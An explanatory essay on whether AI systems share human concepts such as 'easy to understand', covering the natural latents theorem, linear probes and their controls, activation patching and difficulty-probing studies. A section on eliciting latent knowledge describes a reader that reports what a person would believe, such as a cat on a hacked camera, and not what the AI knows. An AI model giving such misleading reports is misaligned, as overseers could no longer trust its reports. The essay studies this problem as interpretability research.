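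The theorem needs a variable that each observation fixes almost completely, but many candidates, like the exact bias, contain leftover randomness. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that every such candidate can be replaced by a nearly determined one, until Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw. In August 2026 Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, which he produced with the help of language models. The replacement's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell's numerical tests suggested the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, an original error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a replacement error below about 1 bit, which would be useless for a yes-or-no concept.

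### Readers in place of coin flips

The same argument works with an explanation in place of the coin and people reading it in place of the flips. Suppose researchers record each of 1,000 readers' reading time, quiz errors and rating for ease, then split the readers at random into two groups. The averages will be nearly the same in both groups, so they are roughly redundant across the groups, as is any reasonably stable ease score calculated from them. If an agent agrees with us about how the groups will respond, and its latent explains what they have in common, then that latent must nearly determine the ease score. This would apply even to an AI that models people as quantum fields.

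That alone does not refute the claim that an AI could lack the concept "easy for people", because the text itself is a latent of the right kind. Once the wording is known, one group's results add almost nothing to a prediction of the other's, so an agent could satisfy the theorem by storing the text word for word. The theorem would then show only that a text's wording largely determines how easy people find it. To conclude that the agent has a concept of ease, we need the argument from economy again, which is strong for language models because their computation is limited.

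Splitting the readers also does not show that ease is one variable. To find that out, we should split the measurements and ask whether the same number explains times, errors and ratings across many texts. Three invented texts show how this could fail:

| Text | Average time | Quiz errors | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear proof | 3 minutes | 10% | 8 |
| A slick but misleading summary | 1 minute | 60% | 8 |
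| The clear proof in tiny print | 6 minutes | 10% | 4 |

Different groups of readers could reproduce each row exactly. But ratings don't distinguish the first text from the second, and errors don't distinguish the first from the third, so no single number can both explain all three measurements and be worked out from each one alone.

Researchers could check real data for this. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the flawed proof, suggests looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. For reading, researchers could take texts with the same average reading time and see whether the error rate still predicts the rating. If it does, reading time does not mediate between error rate and rating. They would then repeat the check holding the error rate fixed, and again holding the rating fixed.

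Even a good fit would not prove that ease exists beyond the measurements. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's complaint that investigators name a factor and then treat it as real in this sense. In his example, saying that certain tests have verbal ability in common only means that their scores are correlated. The theorem partly answers his complaint. It shows that other agents must have the variable in some form, whatever they call it, but only if the variable passes both conditions.

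### If ease takes several variables

If it takes several latents to account for times, errors and ratings, two agents can share the full set of latents but divide it up differently. Like Yudkowsky's system with its seven readings, one of them might also never combine the numbers into a single verdict of "easy".

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with such collections. *A summary of condensation* explains that the theory labels each latent by the set of observations it helps to produce, and scores a model by how little unnecessary information its latents add for each set of observations. For example, a variable for print size might affect only reading times, while one for missing steps in the argument might affect reading times, errors and ratings. If two agents both have perfect scores, they must agree about each latent combined with every latent that affects all the same observations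 and more. In this example, they would share the missing-steps variable by itself, because no latent affects a larger set. They would share the print-size variable only in combination with the missing-steps variable, so one agent might mix some information about missing steps into its print-size variable.

Natural latents are the special case in which a single latent affects every observation. But perfect scores are very hard to achieve, because each observation must by itself reveal every latent that affects it. For example, a reading time would have to reveal both the print size and the missing steps. A weaker version of the theorem covers imperfect scores and allows information to leak between neighbouring concepts.

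*Nonparametric identification of latent concepts* proves that a learner can also identify hidden concepts by comparing several classes of observations, if the classes are diverse enough. The learner doesn't have to assume what kind of concepts they are. Textbooks, contracts and recipes might be diverse enough for a learner to tell long words apart from missing steps, since they probably combine the two in different proportions.

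### When the agents predict differently

A more capable AI will not make exactly the same predictions as people, and a small difference can undo the guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell published a counterexample themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A million random bits go into a communication line and a million come out. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, but each leaves a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the other is right. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

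One commenter replied that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the line, so their concepts should differ, and doubted that two networks with slightly different training data would differ this way. Another thought it natural for a little evidence to change someone's concepts, as when one decisive experiment settles a dispute between theories of the brain. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that closeness in the usual mathematical sense does not guarantee shared concepts.

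Two results partly address this problem. Wentworth and Lorell proved a bound for one way of constructing latents, but it gets worse as the number of observations grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that a latent is approximately natural for each set of predictions in a mixture if it stays natural when the mixture's weights change. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader hoped that a superintelligence would have to share human concepts wherever it predicts only slightly better than people do. The reply was that this would follow if the theorem held for slightly different predictions, but in general it does not.

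Wentworth has long worked on the broader problem of translating a goal from one model's variables into another's. In the easy case, which the theorem covers, both models receive the same inputs. In the hard case, one system might learn from infrared images and another from ordinary photographs, and something the first observes directly might be a latent variable for the second. Someone would have to work out which parts of the two models are about the same thing before translating the goal.

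The concept "hard for me" raises a similar difficulty. People could record an AI's errors and computing time over many attempts at a problem, and anyone explaining what the attempts had in common would need a variable for how hard the problem is for that AI. But the AI may not predict its own attempts, and then the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem therefore supports a shared concept of "easy for people" far better than a shared concept of "hard for me".

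### Concepts that exist only as a function

The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it. Suppose Bob stores his 500 coin flips in encrypted form. His latent still determines the bias, and someone with the key could easily calculate it, but a probe would almost certainly fail. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* criticizes the theory more generally for not addressing the form in which a system holds its abstractions.

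It also doesn't establish anything about motives, since an agent can know the coin's bias and have no interest in betting. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a bridge between a network's internal model and a human's, and connects them with the problem of saying what human values are about. That would help someone specify a goal, but getting a system to pursue it is a separate task.

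### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues as evidence that different networks largely converge on common internal representations. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that the usual measures of similarity tend to rise just because networks get deeper or wider. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. This pattern fits a shared grouping of similar texts better than a shared scale from the easiest text to the hardest.

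Convergence can also have a cause unrelated to natural latents. Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks, in which each layer only takes weighted sums. They show that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from a rotation. Most networks that would do the task equally well lack this property, so it comes from the standard training procedure. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down.

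None of these results measures mediation or redundancy inside a network. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* criticises the research programme for being slow to reach major empirical tests. A reply says there is plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that for the unsettled details it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the paper's two authors also warned that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". A language model predicts text, so even a latent that mediates perfectly between two passages may be a variable of the writing and not of the world it describes.

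## Testing whether a system uses a concept we can already name

The natural latents theorem can show that a concept must be derivable from a system's world model, but not that the system uses the concept. Researchers who can already name the concept can look for it with a probe, run controls on the result, and then intervene to test whether the system uses it.

### Collecting examples and training the probe

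A probe for "easy to understand" needs training texts that differ in ease and, as far as possible, in nothing else. A good pair would be two explanations of why the sky is blue with the same facts and length, one that readers followed and one that confused them. For each text, the researchers save the numbers that one layer of the system produces, usually at the last word or averaged over the whole text.

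A linear probe turns those numbers into a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the layer's activations. Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that easy texts score high and hard ones low. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations extend along it. The researchers repeat this at every layer and test each probe on texts they held back. They should pick the best layer before looking at the test texts, since one layer out of thirty may do well by luck.

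A probe may score highly on the test texts because the network represents ease. It may also score highly because the probe itself computes ease from simpler information in the network's activity, such as word length, as nonlinear probes on the Othello network computed "black" from "mine" and whose turn it was. Or the probe may be detecting something that tends to go with ease, such as brevity.

### Probes that detect a correlate

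*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with a small calculation that accuracy cannot rule out a correlate. Applied to ease and brevity, the calculation compares a score that depends only on ease with one that also adds half a point for brevity.

| Text | Ease only | Ease plus half a point for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and short | 1 | 1.5 |
| Easy and long | 1 | 1 |
| Hard and short | 0 | 0.5 |
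| Hard and long | 0 | 0 |

Both scores put every easy text above every hard one, so both get a perfect 1 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen easy text outscores a randomly chosen hard one. But shortening a text without making it any easier raises only the second score. Klein measures this as

nuisance sensitivity = average change in score when only the nuisance changes ÷ average gap in score between the two classes

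For the second score, if the four kinds of text are equally common, this is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5.

Klein then measured it on two language models, using 70 ordinary linear readouts for each of four pairs of concept and nuisance. In the training texts, the concept and the nuisance went together 90 per cent of the time. The test edits changed only the nuisance. For example, an edit might change a restaurant review's comments on the food but not those on the service. Klein kept an edit only if two other language models judged that it had worked. The table shows the range of sensitivity among readouts that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

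| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good restaurant service | Good food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon rather than nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In the worst case, rewriting the comments about food moved the "service" score more than four fifths of the way to the other class. Swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06. More accurate readouts were not reliably less sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

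The probes learned to use the first person from Klein's training sample. In ordinary product reviews, unhappy customers write "I" about as often as happy ones, yet the probes relied on it at least as much as on negation, which does go with complaints. When Klein balanced the sample, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in every case except the restaurant reviews. So anyone training a probe for ease should include as many long texts as short ones among both the easy and the hard texts.

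Klein also tried choosing the readout that did best on texts where the concept and the nuisance disagree. When the candidates included readouts that first remove the nuisance's direction, this lowered the sensitivity in every setting and reduced AUROC by at most 0.007 on average. For surgeons and nurses, the sensitivity fell from 0.22 to 0.03 on the Qwen model, but for restaurant reviews it fell only from 0.69 to 0.34. The method works only if someone thinks of the nuisance beforehand. It also addresses only what the score responds to in a text, and a score that responds to ease alone could still play no role in the network's computation.

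### Controls for a probe that does the work itself

A flexible probe can learn almost any labels, so researchers compare it with a second probe that learns meaningless ones. The difference is called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on shuffled labels

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed for grammatical labels. Each word gets one random label wherever it appears, so "river" might always be labelled a verb. If a probe scores 95 per cent on real parts of speech and 70 per cent on the random labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 25 points, and much of its success may come from memorising words.

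When researchers shuffle labels among whole texts, selectivity is less informative. Nothing about a new text helps to predict a random label, so the second probe will score about as well as guessing, and selectivity will be roughly the first probe's accuracy above chance. A probe that computes the concept itself would easily pass this control. To detect this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network with the same design.

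*FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial robots, shows how much these extra controls matter. It gives a model a stream of readings from a robot arm, such as joint positions and forces, and asks questions about them. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant concept, or because it has the concept but fails to express it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained probes on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and asked it the same questions in words.

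| Accuracy | Is there a fault? | Which of six faults is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Probe on statistics of the raw signals | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| The model's own answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The probe for the presence of a fault had a selectivity of 0.34, so it scored about 0.49 on shuffled labels. The model answered every time that there was a fault, although only 38 per cent of the recordings contained one. From those two results alone, the model would seem to represent the faults but be unable to report them. *FactoryBench* describes this as a failure to read out a concept that is present.

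The other controls show that this description is too generous. A probe on an untrained network did just as well, and so did a probe on simple statistics of the signals. The information was already in the input, and the model's layers passed it along. *FactoryBench* acknowledges that training added nothing here. The fault is therefore decodable, but these results give no reason to call it native. The score of 0.83 is also less impressive than it looks, because answering "no fault" every time would have scored about 0.62.

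The researchers conclude that the model has no learned representation of the type of fault. This conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one small model, linear probes and 61 test items, and such a test could miss a difference between the trained and untrained networks. The comparison between the probe and the model's answers is also uneven, because the probe learned from labelled recordings and the model had to answer without examples.

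### Dividing a layer among many concepts

Balancing the examples works for one or two nuisances, but there may be dozens. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, test many labelled concepts together and measure how much of the variation in a layer's activity belongs to each. They include the outcome the network is supposed to predict, and the shares add up to one:

share of concept 1 + share of concept 2 + … + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

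To find the shares, the method finds the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of the layer's numbers that vary together most strongly. It subtracts that pair and repeats the search on what remains, until a new pair would add less than 1 per cent of the total association. It then divides each pair's share among the original concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. If "easy" comes first and "short" second, "short" gets credit only for variation that "easy" has not explained.

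In one experiment, the team trained image networks to recognise skin cancer and pasted an artificial microscope lens onto some of the pictures. One network never saw the lens during training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. The team tested this network on sets of pictures in which the lens's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned the lens less than 1 per cent of the total score for all concepts in the last two layers. The linear probe's share for the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent, even though the network had not changed.

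Other networks were trained on images in which up to 90 per cent of the melanomas showed the lens, and ICON's share for the lens at the output rose to 43 per cent. Both the clean network and a network that relied on the lens represented it in their early layers, as expected for anything visible in a picture, but only the network that relied on it carried it through to the output. Following a concept from layer to layer therefore gives some evidence that the network uses it, which a probe at a single layer does not.

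The team also applied ICON to a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, probably because older people are more often retired. ICON gave employment almost no importance, and a separate statistical test found no clear sign that the network's estimate depended on it after accounting for age. The test found small dependencies on the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, including the date of the scan.

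ICON is still far from exact. In a simulation where the team knew the correct shares, its errors at two inner layers were 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 1 means complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. ICON's rule for shared variation is also a convention, so if a network used both ease and brevity, and the two nearly always went together, the weaker one could get a share close to zero. A small share is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing, and Rane and colleagues recommend following ICON with more direct tests.

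### Removing a concept

The most direct tests change the network's activity. To remove a concept, researchers take out the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Here w is the direction scaled to length 1, and w · h is how far the activity h extends along it. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The later layers then run on h′, and the researchers check how the output changes. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. Wang and colleagues describe the change in performance after the removal as an estimate of how much the removed information contributed.

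Removing any direction may do some damage, so researchers should compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction. Harding's point about surviving copies also applies, so they should train a new probe on the altered activity and remove any information about ease that it still detects.

Suppose removing the probe's direction makes a model worse at predicting which explanation a class will prefer, and removing a random direction does not. The model then depends on something along the probe's direction for this prediction. That may not be ease, because the probe may have mixed ease with brevity, in which case removing its direction removes some of both. If performance does not change, the model may not need ease for this task, or it may have a second representation of ease, perhaps in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

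### Copying activity from one input to another

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activity on one input with the corresponding part from another. Researchers often call the general method activation patching. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. We run it on 2, 3 and 4, which should give 9, and on 5, 1 and 7, which should give 13. Then we run the first input again, but replace the activity that we think holds 2 + 3 with the activity from the second run that we think holds 5 + 1.

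If we are right, the network now computes 6 + 4 and answers 10. Neither input normally produces 10, so this answer is good evidence that we have found the sum of the first two numbers and that the later layers use it. An answer of 13 would suggest that we copied too much and reproduced the second run. If the answer is still 9, we may have copied the wrong part, or the network may add the numbers in a different order.

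For ease, researchers could copy only the reading along the probe's direction from an easy text A into a hard text B:

h_B′ = h_B + (w · h_A − w · h_B) w

The network then has the ease reading from A and everything else from B. Unlike removal, this gives the direction a value that some real text produces, although the combination may still never occur naturally.

The conclusion depends on which behaviour researchers check afterwards. If the copied reading changes only whether the model calls B easy, or how it expects a pupil to reply to B, the model uses the concept descriptively. If it also changes whether the model sends the pupil B or another draft, that is evidence of a motivational role, though, as before, a correlate such as brevity could explain the change.

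| Test | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, with controls | The activity carries information about ease that training helped to make available | The information may be there in a form this probe cannot detect |
| Removal | The task depends on ease or on a correlate that shares its direction | The network may have another copy, or may not need ease for this task |
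| Interchange | Later layers treat the copied activity as a reading of ease in this task | The researchers may have copied the wrong part, or the network may not use ease here |

### What feeds the probe and what feeds the output

A single direction may combine the work of many parts of a network. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace these parts using transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but reproduce part of a network's computation instead of its activity. They traced the features that raise a probe's score, whereas earlier researchers traced the features that make a particular next word likely. Palit and colleagues then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. Removing them from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, had the following effects.

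| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The separation is clear for toxicity but weaker for truthfulness. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the probe reduced the toxicity score but left the truthfulness score unchanged. Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing something and saying it depend on separate mechanisms.

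The result is also consistent with the probe detecting features that the model does not use. The features behind more than half of the toxicity score had no effect on which word the model produced, so this experiment gives no evidence that the model was using them. The model may not have needed them for these prompts. One of the paper's examples is a report that quotes harassment and then continues neutrally, where the next word might be "removed" whether or not the model represents the quotation as toxic. The features might matter several words later, or change the probabilities without changing the most likely word. Part of the separation between the probe's features and those that affect the next word also follows from the design, because a feature that the trace had linked to the next word could not count as specific to the probe.

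The traces are more useful for showing what a probe detects. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for swear words and slurs and the other for insults about people's intelligence. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. A feature for "reasoning" responded to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual". An ease probe might similarly depend on a few phrases that textbooks use, and researchers could not tell this from its accuracy.

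### Translating what the system knows or predicting a person

Each probe is built to answer one question about one concept. Researchers would like a tool that uses a system's internal activity to answer, in ordinary language, any question about what the system knows, even if the system does not think in human concepts. Building such a tool is the problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who posed it, worried that a tool trained on human answers might learn to predict what a person would say instead of translating what the system knows.

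In his formal set-up, a person's model of the world has four parts:

- S, the possible histories of the world;
- P, how likely each history is;
- Ω, the possible observations, such as videos;
- O, which gives the observation that each history would produce.

The AI sees the same observations but has its own histories S′, its own probabilities P′ and its own O′. A person who sees the video ω works out which histories could have produced it and answers the question q from those:

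HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The reader that researchers want would start from the AI's beliefs about what happened. It would use a translation c to turn the AI's histories into human ones, and then answer:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Suppose a security video shows a cat in a room. A person watching it is 99 per cent sure that the cat is there. The AI has noticed a pattern in the pixels that means nothing to people, and is 95 per cent sure that someone has hacked the camera and the room is empty. If asked whether there is a cat, a translator would answer that there probably isn't, while a reader that predicts the person's answer would say that there is.

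The second reader also connects the AI's model to the human one, but by an indirect route. It takes a history in the AI's model, works out what the camera would show, and infers what a person would believe after seeing it:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

| The AI's history | Result of c | Result of c* |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cat in the room | A cat | A cat |
| Someone has hacked the camera to show a cat | A hacked camera | A cat |

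Ordinary training does not favour the translator. If the training data includes the hacked video, people will label it "cat" and the translator will lose marks for a correct answer. If the trainers use only videos where they are sure of the answer, both readers will get full marks, and training may produce whichever is simpler. The translator needs c, which might be very complicated if the two models divide up the world differently. The other reader needs the human model, which may be fairly simple, since people presumably learned it by looking for simple explanations of what they saw. Christiano thought the wrong reader could well be the simpler one, but he was not confident of this, and he did not think human minds work as they do in his set-up.

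Christiano considered several remedies. One relies on c* behaving oddly when the AI's history changes slightly. It maps a perfect fake to a real cat, but a fake with one visible glitch to a hacked camera. A good translation should be smoother, so that changing a history and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then making the corresponding change. This resembles de Blanc's requirement that his two maps agree with both models' predictions. Christiano could not see how to apply the smoothness requirement, because researchers would first have to know what "turn the camera slightly to the left" corresponds to inside the AI's model. Another remedy is to add more sensors, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, until predicting what a person would conclude from all of them becomes harder than translating. This might fail if a capable system can always fool the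 new sensors too.

Christiano was more optimistic about concepts that people lack altogether. Suppose the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's has only "sick". The translation has to discard the bacteria, so the illness will look like chance to the person. He first expected this loss to be a severe problem, because the discarded details might determine whether a plan is safe. He later came to think, tentatively, that events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand, and that researchers can ask about those consequences. This is plausible for bacteria, which make people ill. It helps less with finding out which concepts affect a system's choices, because a motive can exist for a long time before it has visible consequences.

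The same choice arises for the earlier example of a slick but misleading summary, which people rate as easy despite failing a quiz on it. A probe trained on people's ratings might learn to predict the rating and report that the summary is easy, while the system itself predicts that most people will misunderstand it. A probe that reports the system's own prediction would agree with the first if the question were only what people will call easy. The two differ over whether people have actually understood, and differ more over the system's concept of "hard for me". People have to guess which problems are hard for an AI, so a probe trained on their guesses may only learn to reproduce them.

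Scoring the translator against the truth would not solve this. Suppose the system wrongly predicts that people will understand a passage. A faithful translator should reproduce that mistaken prediction, but researchers who score it against actual quiz results will mark it wrong and push it towards correcting the system. They would end up with a good predictor of reading difficulty that reveals little about the concepts the system uses.

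### Interpretations that make any answer true

Even a reader that always translates honestly can be wrong, because training has to determine what each part of the network means. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to every word in a set of sentences, and a sentence is true under an interpretation if it holds with those meanings. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. So if people supply a consistent list of answers and the network has enough parts, a training procedure could match words to those parts in a way that makes every answer true. For example, "diamond" might stand for the activity that the network uses for eggs.

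Probes have a simple version of the same problem. A linear probe that reads 4,000 numbers from a network can normally fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,000 texts, including labels from coin flips, so it can make the network appear to represent any labeling of those texts.

Testing on new examples and preferring simple interpretations each eliminate most of these accidental fits, but some wrong interpretations would survive both. A reader could predict the person's answer and then assign words to parts of the network in whatever way makes that answer true. It would be as accurate on new questions as its predictions of the person's answers. If the network already contains a model of people, as a good language model surely does, the reader could use that model and report its answers as the system's own view.

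Interventions can rule out more interpretations. If "diamond" stands for a certain pattern of activity, then changing that pattern should change what the system does about diamonds. The egg interpretation would fail this test if the change affected what the system does about eggs but not what it does about diamonds. Researchers still have to limit how complicated an interpretation can be, because a complicated enough one could do the system's computation itself.

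Another proposal is to train the reader on the judgements of interpretability experts, who would examine specified parts of the network and say what each does. This would reward the reader for using the network's structure, but the reader would also learn any mistake the experts make consistently. The experts could also trace a concept from its first appearance in training, as historians trace the name "Neptune" back to the planet's naming in 1846. A part of the network that formed while the system was learning to recognise cats is more likely to be about cats than a part that happens to fit the labels afterwards.

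Wang and colleagues have followed named concepts through training in something like this way, though for a different purpose. They looked at 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, in two language models at 19 stages of training. At each stage they measured how sensitive the model's error in predicting the next word was to changes along the probe's directions. If those directions make up a fraction k/d of the layer's dimensions and account for a share π of the sensitivity, then

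engagement = log₂(π ÷ (k/d))

For example, directions that make up 0.1 per cent of the dimensions and account for 0.8 per cent of the sensitivity have an engagement of 3, because 0.8 is 2³ times 0.1. The team then subtracts the engagement of a probe trained on random labels and calls the result Concept Energy.

The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For several concepts, Concept Energy then fell while the probe remained accurate, so a model's predictions can become less sensitive to a concept that stays just as decodable. Tracking these measures through training could reveal an interpretation that fits only the finished network, but not one that predicts people's labels equally well at every stage, because the directions still come from probes trained on those labels.

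## What experiments show about understanding a concept and acting on it

Mathematics problems are a good test of the concept of ease because a problem can be hard for people and easy for a model, or the reverse. Researchers can measure both kinds of difficulty and use probes to test which ones a network represents. If a network represented only difficulty for people, that would fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might lack the concept of ease as it applies to itself.

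### Hard for people and hard for models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. One set of difficulty ratings came from students' results in the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and another from people's results on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. The AMC ratings use item response theory, a method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. In its simplest form,

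P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it.

The ratings for the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K were based on language models' results rather than people's. The probes read each model's activity after it had processed a problem but before it wrote an answer. Lugoloobi and Russell scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if a probe orders the problems as the ratings do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

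| Problems | Source of the ratings | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics | Students | 0.88 |
| Codeforces programming | Human contestants | 0.81 |
| GSM8K arithmetic | Language models | 0.58 |

Larger models did somewhat better on the AMC problems, but size made little difference on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for people much better than how hard it is for language models.

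The comparison cannot establish this, because the two sets of mathematics problems differ in more than their ratings. GSM8K contains only elementary arithmetic, so there may be less variation in difficulty for a probe to detect. Its ratings also came from a public ranking of many other models, so a network could accurately represent which problems are hard for it without matching those ratings.

### What is hard for the model itself

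Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) later fixed both flaws in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They used the same AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty, and measured difficulty for a model by how often that model solved each problem over repeated attempts. They trained the probes on 640 problems and tested them on 2,975 others. For comparison, they made the same predictions from weighted counts of the words in each problem, without looking inside the network.

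| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: word counts | Own success rate: probe | Own success rate: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

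The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning GPT-OSS writes before it answers. At every setting, difficulty for humans was easier to decode than the model's own success rate, and the gap grew with more reasoning.

The word counts, however, suggest that most of the information about human difficulty is already in the wording of the problem. The network's activity improves the correlation with human difficulty by only 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's own success rate. Gains at different points on the scale are not strictly comparable, but these figures do not suggest that the networks specialise in human difficulty.

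The success rates are also noisier than the human ratings. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave GPT-OSS only five attempts per problem, compared with fifty for the Qwen models. If a model solves a problem half the time, its estimated success rate has a standard error of √(0.25/5), or about 0.22, with five attempts and about 0.07 with fifty. This noise lowers the best correlation any probe could achieve. It does not by itself explain why the correlation fell as GPT-OSS reasoned more, since every setting had five attempts. A simpler explanation is that the result of a long calculation depends on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activity.

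Difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for people. As GPT-OSS reasoned more, the correlation between the difficulty the probe predicted for the model and the difficulty for people fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The probe for the model's own success also predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. This is evidence that the model has the descriptive ability in its own case, at least in the weak sense that a probe can decode information about its chances of success.

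Lugoloobi and colleagues used this information to send each problem to a model that was likely to solve it cheaply. On one set of mathematics problems, this method matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70 per cent lower cost. The model itself, however, may not use this information.

GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even those it could reliably solve. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this to mean that the model's reasoning length follows human difficulty and not its own chance of failing. If they are right, the model is a good example of a system without "hard for me" in its motives, since it sets its effort by what is hard for people. However, problems that people find hard often need more steps, and a solution with more steps takes longer to write even when the model is certain of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare problems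 with equally long solutions.

### Whether another model could tell as much

Information about a model's chance of success may just be information about the question. One test is to have a second model read the same question and check whether its activity predicts the first model's failures as well as the first model's own activity does. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

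Across all the questions, a model's own activity had no consistent advantage over another model's. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems, so signs of an error in one model's activity could also predict an error by the other. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

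On these questions, a model's own activity predicted its success better than another model's activity did in all nine combinations of model and factual test. The advantage closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a version of the experiment that added a larger fourth model, the figures for Gemma on one factual test imply an improvement from chance, about 0.50, to about 0.53. There was no advantage in mathematics, though on one of the two tests any given pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

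This difference makes sense because whether a model can recall the birthplace of a minor poet depends on what that model stored in training, while the difficulty of an equation depends mostly on the equation itself. The advantage on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which would fit retrieval from memory.

So there is some evidence for a concept like "I don't know this", but none here for a private concept of "this calculation is hard for me". The network could still have a concept of difficulty for itself without a private signal, just as a cyclist can judge how hard a hill will be for her from its steepness, which any bystander can also see. To show that the concept is missing, researchers would have to find that nothing in the network represents its own chances of success, and the probes on the AMC problems found at least some information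 about them.

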